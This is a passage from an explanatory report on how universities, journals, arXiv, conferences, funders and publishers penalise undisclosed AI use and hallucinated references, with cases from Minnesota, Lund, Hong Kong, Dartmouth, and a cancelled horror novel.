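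So far the main rulings have gone against him. The federal court dismissed his suit in October 2025, partly because he had not used all the remedies available in Minnesota. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* notes that the dismissal was without prejudice, which generally leaves a plaintiff free to file again. On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. He had complained that the university interrupted him, limited his cross-examination, admitted an AI-probability score over his objection and gave him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court found no breach of the university's procedures and held that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months. Some of his other lawsuits were still open later in February.

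The court decided only whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, not whether the student had used AI. The judgment is therefore better evidence of how much freedom American universities have than of what happened in the exam. The Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion* described him as apparently the first student the university had expelled over AI.

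### A doctorate kept in Lund

Sweden's national misconduct board, Npof, found research misconduct in a doctoral thesis at Lund University that contained 14 fabricated references. The author received a reprimand but kept the doctorate. Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that the list of references included non-existent sources, wrong titles and wrong DOIs, the codes that identify published articles online.

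The author denies using any AI tools and blames the mistakes in the bibliography on stress and the software that compiled it. The author argued that these mistakes were neither forgery nor plagiarism because all the references in the main text were correct, and said that a correct list had gone to the examining committee. The Groningen student whom the Dutch Council of State cleared gave a similar explanation, although he admitted using ChatGPT.

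Two features of the Swedish system explain why a finding of misconduct did not affect the degree. First, Npof's task is to assess whether misconduct occurred, as the University of Borås' *Research misconduct investigation* explains, and other bodies decide what follows. Second, according to Lundagård, the author may keep the title because the supervisor and the examining committee had already approved the thesis and the author had defended it.

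That fits a general principle of Swedish administrative law, under which an authority may not normally change a decision in someone's favour to that person's disadvantage. The Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 allows exceptions, including one for decisions that are wrong because the person supplied incorrect or misleading information. The 14 invented references arguably count as such information, but a university would have to show that they caused the committee to pass a thesis it should have failed. That is difficult if the references in the text were right and the committee had a correct list. The exception would fit much better if a chatbot had written the whole thesis.

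Dutch and American universities have more freedom to revoke a doctorate, but even there a faulty bibliography would be weak grounds if the research was sound.

### The Hebei thesis, and whether anyone has lost a degree

In October 2026, anonymous critics in China accused a new graduate of Hebei University of using AI to help write a doctoral thesis on inscriptions from the Liao dynasty. They alleged that it contained many fabricated references, made-up publisher names, basic historical errors and sentences typical of AI. China National Radio (2026) reported that on 9 October the university announced it had set up a working group and begun an investigation. The university promised "zero tolerance" if it confirmed misconduct.

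The university has announced an investigation into these allegations but no finding. If it confirms them, the fabricated references may matter more than the use of AI. China's Degree Law names fabrication but not AI, so the references would give the university a clearer legal basis for revocation.

As far as is known, no university revoked a degree in any of the cases described here. Universities may have revoked degrees over the use of language models in other cases that went unreported. Revocations could also still come, because nobody could have used ChatGPT for a thesis before the end of 2022, and universities have often revoked degrees many years after awarding them.

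### A professor and a student in Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong had to deal with a doctoral student and a professor over a paper on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong, published in the journal *China Population and Development Studies* in October 2025. The university's investigation confirmed that some of the paper's references were to non-existent publications generated by AI, and that the student, who was involved in the research, had not disclosed this. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that the journal retracted the paper on 15 December, two days before the university announced its findings.

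Professor Paul Yip was the corresponding author, responsible for dealing with the journal. He stepped down as associate dean of social sciences, left the research committees of the faculty and the university, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The university listed these departures among its "disciplinary actions and appropriate measures", but The Standard wrote that he had resigned, so it isn't clear how much choice he had. The announced measures did not include dismissal from his professorship.

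The university referred the student to its disciplinary procedures but did not say in its statement what penalty might follow. That protects the student's privacy but prevents anyone outside the university from comparing the student's outcome with the professor's. A lighter penalty for the professor would be defensible if he did not know about the invented sources, although he had still put his name to a paper whose references nobody had checked properly.

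### The Dartmouth provost

In September 2026, The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reported that the detector Pangram had labelled several articles by Dartmouth's provost, the college's chief academic officer, as AI-written. Schnell told the student newspaper that he used AI to make writing more efficient, but not as a "substitute" for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship".

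Schnell had used the college's own account with the chatbot Claude, so the college could read the logs. The advisory committee that examined his writing had these logs as better evidence, and did not use Pangram or any other AI tool. For a chemistry article on which he was the sole author, he had asked Claude to act as a referee, correct the manuscript and its computer code, and produce new figures. In one message he told Claude that ChatGPT had drafted a response and asked whether Claude would now change anything in its own version. The journal required authors to disclose this kind of use, but he had disclosed nothing.

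Schnell told the college's president that he had relied on the journal's pre-2025 instructions and that the new ones did not cover what he had done, although disclosure "would have been the best approach". The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On 6 October, during the review, he wrote to the journal to declare that he had used ChatGPT, but he did not mention Claude. The committee's other example was a column in the *Washington Post*. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reported that the column was about AI cheating.

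These two examples cannot show how often Schnell broke disclosure rules, because the committee had about a month and deliberately looked for pieces where a publisher had a rule, records of AI use survived and the disclosure was missing or incomplete. The committee also complained that Schnell had not cooperated enough. He handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal chatbot accounts, and he neither met the committee at the time it requested nor suggested another. His lawyer questioned the fairness of the process, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026).

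On 28 October, Dartmouth College's president announced in *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that Schnell had resigned as provost and was leaving the college. "This was his decision," she wrote. He therefore received no formal penalty, though he lost more than Yip did. He had not been accused of inventing sources or results, and a scientist who used Claude in the same way but disclosed it in two sentences might well have had no trouble with the journal.

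### Whether penalties fall hardest on those with least standing

It is tempting to conclude that universities expel students and let professors off. Sweden offers the fairest comparison, because three people there got into trouble over false quotations or references under the same national system:

| Person | False material | Who examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teacher | Three invented quotations in a take-home exam | University disciplinary board, then two courts | Six-week suspension, which the courts overturned |
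| Author of the Lund thesis | 14 fabricated references | Npof | Finding of misconduct and a reprimand; doctorate kept |
| Lund professor assessing a colleague | Nine of ten cited articles wrong in an expert opinion | Npof declined the case | Gave up the assignment and the fee |

Universitetsläraren reported in February 2026 that the professor "is working as usual" and had just received internal research funding from Lund. The student had the least false material of the three and was the only one a university tried to exclude. A student who had submitted the professor's appendix as coursework would quite likely have been suspended.

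But three cases are very few, and they differ in more than rank. An exam is meant to test what a student can do unaided, so false material in it defeats its purpose, whereas the professor says the appendix played no part in the assessment. The student also won in court, so people of lower rank do not always fare worse in the end.

Schnell, at Dartmouth, held the most senior post of anyone in these cases, and his seniority seems to have made things worse for him. The president said she expected senior leaders "to hold themselves to the highest standards". A newspaper would also have had little reason to run an unknown lecturer's articles through a detector. Hans Bonde was also found to have committed misconduct, despite his long career as a professor.

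How easily a university can withhold something explains these outcomes better than a person's standing alone. The Dubai student had passed everything except the thesis, so the university only had to refuse to let him finish. The Lund author had already received the doctorate, so revoking it would have meant reversing a final decision. Both theses contained invented references, and the timing of the discovery may have mattered as much as the seriousness of the misconduct. A professor's job is also hard to take away. Npof found a professor at Halmstad University guilty of intentionally plagiarising a student's report, and the professor appealed to three bodies. The vice-chancellor did not ask a separate national board to consider dismissal until October 2025, a year and a half after the finding, according to Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary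 Board* (2025). Students have less protection, and they need the university's approval every term.

Standing probably has more influence on the procedure and on what happens afterwards. Schnell could resign before anyone proposed a penalty, and Yip could give up an administrative post and remain a professor. The Minnesota student's informal option was expulsion, and an expelled foreign student may also have to leave the country. Money also helps. The Adelphi student's lawsuit cost his family six figures. An executive MBA student has sued Yale over a suspension for alleged AI use, which he says rested on a biased detector, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025). Most students could not afford either lawsuit.

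Penalties may fall most heavily on the students who are worst at hiding their misuse of AI. Thomas Lancaster, who studies academic integrity at Imperial, told The Guardian that AI misuse is very hard to prove when a student knows how to edit the output. Students who are short of time or write poor English are less able to do that. It is unknown whether these students receive more or heavier penalties, because the British, Swedish and Imperial figures are not broken down by first language, disability or nationality. Imperial already publishes the penalty for each proven case, so it could find out by adding those details to its records. With only 12 cases a year, it would have to combine data from several years or several universities to avoid identifying anyone.

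## Retractions, submission bans and funding bans

Journals often learn about a bad paper from a reader. Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, was looking for two references a colleague could not find, both cited in an article about mental health after bowel surgery. She discovered that 12 of the article's 14 references did not exist. She wrote to the publisher, Springer Nature, which told Retraction Watch it was looking into the matter. Other readers post their doubts on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers.

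### From complaint to notice

The editor normally asks the authors to explain and, if their answer is unsatisfactory, may ask their university to investigate. The journal can then retract the paper or publish a milder notice. A correction fixes an error in a paper that is still reliable. An expression of concern warns readers of serious doubts about a paper, usually during an investigation or after an inconclusive one.

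The bowel surgery article shows how hard it can be to choose between them. Its only author, a psychologist, acknowledged that the references were false. She said she had used AI tools while drafting and had accidentally submitted the wrong version, and she mentioned a brain injury as context. She then sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, four of which it could verify, and later a third list of 25, which all appeared to be real. She said the article's claims remained unchanged. If the journal prints the third list as a correction, every claim will have a real source, but readers will not know whether the author relied on those sources when writing the article.

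Springer Nature's research integrity director, Chris Graf, told Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, that the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example in a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. More often, Graf said, invented references reflect broader problems with the content. This approach puts the burden of proof on the author, whereas a Dutch examination board must itself prove a student's fraud. The difference is defensible as long as the journal is judging only the paper.

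There is little guidance on banning authors. COPE has advised against blacklisting, but that advice was about authors who had only withdrawn an accepted paper, which is much less serious than citing invented sources. Some editors have chosen a penalty short of a ban. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She does not let authors resubmit the same work, but they can still send her a different paper.

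### Undisclosed use when the findings stand

COPE's 2025 guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement among the grounds for retraction. Journals that applied this strictly would have to retract a large part of what they publish. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) cites a study in which an American medical journal found some AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, though only 9% of researchers disclosed any when the journal asked.

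In the cases that became public, journals acted when there were signs beyond AI use that a paper was unreliable. The retracted Hong Kong fertility paper, for instance, contained invented references as well as undisclosed AI use. Grove (2026) reports in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* that the British Educational Research Association (BERA), which publishes several journals, removed 19 papers in May 2026 amid concerns that references were AI-generated. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, wants BERA to retract more. He argues that AI drove "the thought and position" of such papers instead of just improving their language. BERA replied that referencing errors do not always indicate AI use and that its editors judge each case by the severity and context of the errors.

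Vainker also thinks that invented references usually mean a model wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise hard to prove. But if a researcher has a model write an entire paper and then checks every reference, the editor won't have that evidence.

### Invented references in a sound paper

Editors and researchers disagree about whether a paper should be retracted if its invented references did not affect the results. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, told Grove that even unintentional invented references merit retraction because they destroy the trust readers need. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal must at least publish a correction, even if the authors disclosed their AI use.

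The *International Dental Journal* corrected a paper with a faulty reference instead of retracting it. Early in 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that the paper had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his work. He reported it on PubPeer in January, and the journal corrected the reference in March. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, said that ChatGPT had suggested possible references and that the authors had checked them all, but that a corrupted one had got into the paper during drafting. A correction seems right, since the citation corresponded to a real work and, according to Duane, the paper's conclusions did not depend on it.

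Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik have proposed treating invented references as research misconduct when they serve as data, as in a literature review or a study of citation patterns. Under this proposal, as under the narrow reading of "data" in the Bonde case, editors would deal with most false references in introductions.

Publishers also differ in how they treat unpublished manuscripts that contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis told Naddaf and Quill that they might reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues. Springer Nature withdraws the submission.

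Readers can learn of the error from a notice, but scholars whose names appear on invented works may never hear of it. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the affected scholars. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah Richardson, a professor, learned from the editor's email in March that a hallucinated citation had involved her work.

### arXiv's one-year ban

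On 14 May 2026, Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the server's penalty for unchecked AI output in a thread on X. As Aaron Tay, a librarian in Singapore, pointed out, he did not publish it on a formal arXiv page. Later statements from arXiv and news reports fill in the procedure:

1. A detection algorithm or a moderator picks out a suspicious paper, or a reader files a complaint under arXiv's code of conduct.
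2. A moderator looks for "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references, a chatbot's offer to make changes, and a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.
3. The chair of the relevant section must confirm the evidence, according to The Next Web.
4. arXiv bans the authors for one year. This typically means everyone listed on the paper, because each author takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated".
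5. The authors can appeal.
6. After the year, arXiv accepts their work only if a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" has already accepted it.

The last step has turned out milder than the announcement suggested. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that a suspended author can ask for reinstatement after the year. He said arXiv will require peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. After three such papers, arXiv typically imposes no further restriction.

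Dietterich told Nature that arXiv already penalised people who broke its code of conduct, but until recently had no standard penalty for misusing AI. arXiv publicised the new penalty to deter others.

The appeal offers less protection than a student would get at many universities. For ordinary moderation decisions, a denied appeal is final and arXiv will not give detailed feedback, according to its help page *Appealing a moderation decision*. Unusual cases can go to the section chair. If appeals against bans work the same way, an author's last resort may be the person who confirmed the ban. arXiv doesn't owe anyone a place to post papers, but a year's absence can be a setback in computer science, where many researchers read new work there first.

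arXiv does not appear to have published the number of bans. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, wrote that in May arXiv banned a group of authors whose papers had hallucinated references, but gave no figure. Without one, nobody outside arXiv can tell whether the rule has affected five people or five hundred.

### Objections to the ban, and arXiv's replies

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cited a study by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. It found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson inferred that arXiv will receive thousands of affected manuscripts every year. Judging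 every case would be a great deal of work for arXiv's staff, but authors have little reason to fear the penalty if only a few cases are judged.

The second half of Richardson's argument is weaker against repeat offenders. If each offending paper carried a 2% chance of an arXiv ban, somebody who posted a single careless paper would face an expected penalty of about a week. Somebody who posted two such papers every month would have a 38% chance of a ban within a year. Sigurðsson, quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, has said that the extra penalties are largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". The psychologist Brian Nosek told *Nature* he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce a substantial portion of the low-quality AI papers. If so, even patchy enforcement could do some good.

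Deciding how to penalize co-authors is harder. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that papers in his field usually have many authors who pass drafts back and forth, which can introduce errors. Under a rule that bans them all, each author has to check every citation. On X, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what would happen if a stranger put his name on an AI-written paper and uploaded it without his knowledge.

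arXiv has a good answer to Kontorovich. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to authors who agreed to be listed. Adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the offender's institution. It would not suspend all the members of a collaboration of thousands either, but would let the collaboration find and discipline whoever posted the paper. That person could still face a suspension from arXiv.

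None of this helps a doctoral student who did agree to be an author, ran the experiments, and trusted a professor to write the introduction. The Danish board allowed for this division of labour in the grant application case, but arXiv's announcement did not. Banning only the submitting author and anyone who wrote the faulty passage would be fairer, but moderators would have to work out who wrote what, which would slow an already overloaded system. arXiv could at least ask every listed author to confirm the submission, as one reply to Dietterich suggested.

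Another critic on X predicted that arXiv would apply the rule selectively and spare well-connected authors. Dietterich agreed that the detection algorithm and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study these biases. The algorithm only flags papers for closer scrutiny, so a false positive should waste a moderator's time without leading to a ban. But if it flags papers by non-native speakers of English more often, moderators will catch a larger share of the invented references in those papers than in others.

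Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, told *Nature* that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this "is not a justification for allowing them to post it on arXiv", and that platforms need to work together. His reply is convincing as a defense of arXiv's own standards, but if platforms cooperate, a researcher banned from one server could be excluded from several.

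### A limit for everyone

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited every author to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. According to 澎湃新闻, fewer than 300 volunteers moderate about 1,000 papers a day.

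The limit is much easier to enforce than the ban because it requires no evidence against anyone, but it also delays honest work. It did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. Victor Galitski, of the University of Maryland, warned that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns submitting.

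### What machine-learning conferences do

The most prestigious outlets in machine learning are conferences, which review full papers and publish those they accept. Two leading conferences responded differently to invented references, mainly because they found the references at different stages.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) hired GPTZero to check references in submissions to its 2026 meeting. The company, which also sells AI detectors, screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. They said they rejected any manuscript in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many they rejected.

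Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers already accepted and presented at NeurIPS 2025 and found hallucinated citations in at least 53. Each had passed three or more reviewers, whom NeurIPS had told to look out for such citations. The NeurIPS board announced no penalties and said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for instance, have given a model part of a citation and asked it to format the rest.

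| | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 | arXiv, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of discovery | During review | After the conference | Before or after posting |
| Response | Rejection of the paper | No penalty announced | One-year ban |
| Target | The paper | None | Typically all the authors |
| Number penalised | Not disclosed | None announced | Not disclosed |

For the same invented reference, an author could therefore lose a conference place at ICLR, face no penalty at NeurIPS, and lose access to arXiv for a year. The NeurIPS board's reasoning would apply equally to many of the papers ICLR rejected. Withdrawing a published paper requires a stronger reason than rejecting a submission, which a conference can do without saying that the findings are wrong.

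GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, though it says a person checked every citation it flagged in NeurIPS papers. Other researchers have also found suspect citations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, cited by Naddaf and Quill, studied nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences. The share with at least one potentially hallucinated citation rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo estimated that 2% to 6% of papers at four other conferences in 2025 had references they could not verify.

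### How many papers have invented references

For a broader estimate, *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells software for checking references. They randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including journal articles, book chapters and conference papers, from five large publishers and across all subjects. The software compared each citation with scholarly databases and the web, then gave every publication a risk score. To recognise errors typical of AI, the company had generated 20,000 papers with two models and studied the mistakes in them.

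Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65, at least one reference was to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear, partly because the cited work was supposedly in regional journals in other languages. If the sample is representative, about 1.6% of all publications contain at least one reference to a work that does not seem to exist, or more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million published in 2025.

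Sampling error alone could put this figure anywhere between about 85,000 and 140,000. The true number may well be higher, because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky, and smaller publishers have fewer resources for screening. Not every untraceable reference came from a language model, but Grounded AI's co-founder Nick Morley considers AI a leading cause because the errors differ from those his team saw before such models became common.

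Maxim Topaz, of Columbia University's School of Nursing, began a much larger study after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into one of his own papers and the journal queried it. His team audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and 97 million references, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Bove, they found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers. The rate rose steeply:

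| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Even so, the biomedical rate for 2025 is only about a seventh of *Nature*'s. The two studies covered different fields and kinds of publication and used different checks, so they do not necessarily conflict. Most of the affected biomedical papers had only one or two fabricated references among several dozen, which suggests carelessness more than wholesale invention.

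Very few of these papers led to a visible penalty. By the time of the audit, journals had retracted fewer than 50 of the affected biomedical papers, or 1.6%. Some of the others may have received corrections, and investigations take time. But with so few retractions, a paper published with a false reference will probably not be retracted, at least for now.

Most penalties are probably imposed before publication. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says that its software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. Publishers may be trying the software first on journals where they expect trouble, but the difference suggests that they catch many invented references in time. Authors who submit such references receive a private rejection or a request for revision, which no public count of penalties includes.

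The problem may also be temporary. In June 2026 Miller predicted that hallucinated references would disappear within "a few years, even months". By late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that they might be "a thing of the past". Better models would spare readers many false citations, but journals and arXiv would lose their easiest evidence that an author had not checked a model's work.

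### Funding bans

A funder can refuse a researcher's applications for years, which may do more damage than any retraction if the laboratory depends on grants. In the United States, the strongest funding ban is debarment, which excludes a person from federal grants and contracts. Debarment by one agency applies across the government and normally lasts no more than three years, although an agency can impose a longer period. The person's name also goes on a public list of exclusions. Federal rules allow agencies to debar people to protect the public interest but not to punish them. HHS can seek debarment after a finding of research misconduct, but it often agrees with the researcher on a period of supervision or voluntary exclusion instead.

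China's National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, publishes notices of its misconduct decisions. The notices name the researchers, describe what they did, and state how long they are barred from applying for grants. Most bans run for a fixed term, but some are permanent. The foundation can also cancel a current grant and demand the money back. A notice is much more likely than a journal's rejection letter to affect a researcher's later career, because universities and future employers can look it up.

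Grove reports that India's Anusandhan National Research Foundation will soon require applicants to declare and explain any retractions from the past five years. Declared retractions will probably count against applicants but won't automatically disqualify them, and the panel can still fund someone who retracted a paper over an honest mistake. Vietnam's science ministry recommends that institutions reclaim funding and bar offenders from future projects. Sholto David, who looks for errors in published research, warned that penalties attached to retractions, such as watchlists or lower university rankings, could discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. India's rule also gives individual authors a reason to fight a retraction they might otherwise accept.

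No one is publicly known to have been debarred in the United States, or banned from funding in China, specifically over text from a language model. A Chinese case could be hard to recognise because a notice may describe a paper as bought or ghostwritten without explaining how the seller produced it. In the United States, debarment is difficult to impose because accurate AI prose usually falls outside the definition of misconduct, even if the researcher concealed the help.

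Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has refused to consider grant applications that AI substantially developed. If it discovers this after awarding a grant, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity. A referral could lead to debarment from federal funding, but only if the office found fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An applicant whose AI-written proposal is accurate and original could therefore lose the grant but remain free to apply for another.

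## Cancelled books and lost contracts

If a publisher suspects that a chatbot wrote a novel, what it can do depends on the contract and on what stage the book has reached, since novelists don't answer to an examination board or misconduct tribunal. A trade publisher pays the author an advance, which it later recovers from her royalties. It usually pays part on signing, part when it accepts the finished manuscript and part on publication.

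### What the contract allows

Besides warranting that the book is original, the author often promises that she is its sole author and that no part of it is in the public domain, meaning free for anyone to copy. A warranty normally applies regardless of fault, so an author whose ghostwriter secretly copied another novel has still broken the warranty of originality, unless the contract limits it to what she knew. The author usually also agrees to cover the publisher's costs if somebody sues over the book, a promise called an indemnity.

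The acceptance clause lets the publisher turn down a manuscript it finds unsatisfactory, so an editor who dislikes the prose doesn't need to prove who or what wrote it. But in *Harcourt Brace Jovanovich v. Goldwater* (1982), a federal court in New York let Senator Barry Goldwater and his co-author keep their advance because the publisher had rejected the manuscript without giving them any real editorial help. A publisher that calls a book badly written when its real concern is AI could face a similar argument that it didn't act in good faith.

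American contracts vary, but the publisher's position is usually something like this:

| Publisher's decision | What it has to show | The advance |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a book it has not bought | Nothing | None paid |
| Reject a delivered manuscript | An honest judgement that the manuscript is unsatisfactory | Author repays, sometimes only if another publisher buys the book |
| Drop a book it has accepted | A breach, or another ground in the contract | If there was no breach, the author generally keeps what she has received |
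| Reclaim the advance for breach of warranty | That a breach is more likely than not | Author repays |

Whether the older wording covers AI is debatable. A chatbot's paragraph may copy nobody and so be "original" in one sense, though the author did not write it. The promise of sole authorship applies more clearly. The Authors Guild's model clauses avoid the problem with a suggested limit of 5%, which would allow about 4,000 machine-written words in an 80,000-word novel. Enforcing the limit would still require someone to identify those words.

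Publishers disagree about whether their contracts need clauses on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that most publishing contracts prohibit AI-generated content. But an executive at one of the five largest American publishers told the Wall Street Journal (republished by To Vima) that the company had decided against specific AI language because the technology changes so quickly. Penguin Random House requires "original" work and has trained its editors to discuss AI with authors individually, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that Austrian publishers have adopted a model contract that requires disclosure.

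Authors also want promises from publishers. Hershberger (2026), in *AG Recommends New Contract Language on Uploading Manuscripts to AI Tools*, describes a clause the Authors Guild proposed in April on the use of generative AI in publishing workflows.

### Doubtful copyright

Publishers worry that they won't be able to sue anyone who copies machine-written text, whereas in a plagiarism case they worry about being sued themselves. A publisher buys the exclusive right to sell a book, and that right is worth little if competitors can legally print the same words.

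The US Copyright Office said in its 2025 report that AI-generated material qualifies for copyright only if a human contributed enough of the expression, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*. Writing prompts is not enough. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that copyright requires a human author.

Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* points out that a publisher could in theory pay millions for a novel that anyone may copy, but calls this an extreme example. Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, but in a novel that mixes human and machine prose, copyright still protects the human passages and can protect the author's arrangement of the rest. The Copyright Office took this approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated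 images. Anyone who wanted to copy from such a novel legally would have to work out which sentences were unprotected.

Copyright registration is a more practical problem. American publishers register books so that they can sue for infringement, and the applicant must declare any AI-generated content that is more than trivial. The law excuses honest mistakes in an application, but not inaccuracies the applicant knew about. A publisher that registers a book despite serious doubts therefore takes a risk, which gives it a reason to act on suspicion before anyone has proved that AI was used.

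The argument is weaker in Britain. Wall explains in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that British law protects computer-generated works and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, though the government has consulted on changing this.

### Three cases from before ChatGPT

Kaavya Viswanathan was a Harvard undergraduate when Little, Brown published her novel *How Opal Mehta Got Kissed, Got Wild, and Got a Life* in April 2006, as part of a two-book deal reported at $500,000. Within three weeks, *The Harvard Crimson* had printed passages from it next to similar ones by the novelist Megan McCafferty. Viswanathan apologised and said she had absorbed McCafferty's words unconsciously. Little, Brown recalled the book and planned a revised edition. In early May, after newspapers reported resemblances to other novels, the publisher cancelled both the revision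 and the second book. McCafferty said she was not seeking compensation, and no lawsuit followed. Viswanathan went on to law school and does not appear to have published another novel.

Quentin Rowan, who wrote as Q. R. Markham, lost his book even faster. Mulholland Books, an imprint of Little, Brown, published his spy thriller *Assassin of Secrets* on 3 November 2011 and withdrew it five days later, after James Bond fans on an internet forum recognised some passages. Rowan admitted that he had assembled much of the book from other people's thrillers. The publisher recalled 6,500 copies and offered readers refunds, and Rowan reportedly had to return a $15,000 advance. None of the writers he copied is known to have sued. In 2013 a small press published his memoir, which deals with the plagiarism.

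Cristiane Serruya, a Brazilian romance writer, self-published her books, so she had no publisher to cancel a contract. In February 2019 the novelist Courtney Milan accused her of copying passages from *The Duchess War* into *Royal Love*. Readers then reported matches with dozens of other books. Serruya blamed a ghostwriter she had hired through the freelance website Fiverr, and took *Royal Love* off sale. The best-selling romance novelist Nora Roberts sued her in Rio de Janeiro that April. The outcome does not seem to have been widely reported, and there is no clear record of Serruya publishing romances under her own name since.

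Little, Brown made its decisions within days, and few people objected, because anyone could compare the pages. Roberts could sue because she owned the copyright in the books she said Serruya had copied. A chatbot's prose usually has no source text to compare it with and no copyright owner who could sue.

### *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman kept as a man's pet. Hachette bought the rights, published the book in Britain in November 2025 and planned an American edition for the following spring.

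Early reviews were mostly good, but some readers thought the prose looked machine-made. According to Wall, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor objected that almost every noun had an adjective, most actions had a simile, and descriptions came in lists of three. A two-hour YouTube video making the same accusation drew over a million views.

On 19 March 2026, a day after *The New York Times* presented Hachette with evidence that the book was AI-generated, the publisher cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. Hachette said it had carried out a thorough and lengthy review. Foster objects in *Tried by Algorithm* that the decision came within about 24 hours of the newspaper's questions, though the review may have begun earlier. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody working on the book at Hachette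 knew about the online discussion, because publishers buy self-published books largely for the attention they attract. If Hachette did know, it should have asked Ballard about the complaints before publishing the British edition.

The readers' evidence is hard to weigh. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment by Minerva Suvanto and colleagues, who gave 119 people pairs of passages, one by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers and the other a rewrite of it by GPT-4.1. Participants identified the AI version 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. But each passage was only about 100 words long, and participants had 90 seconds to decide. Someone who reads an entire novel has much more evidence. Repetition across 200 pages could be a real clue, but it could also reflect the author's own habits, such as a fondness for similes.

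Ballard denies using AI. She told *The New York Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge, and that she could not give details because she was pursuing legal action. Her account implies that some AI-generated or AI-altered text may have got into the book, but it doesn't establish how much.

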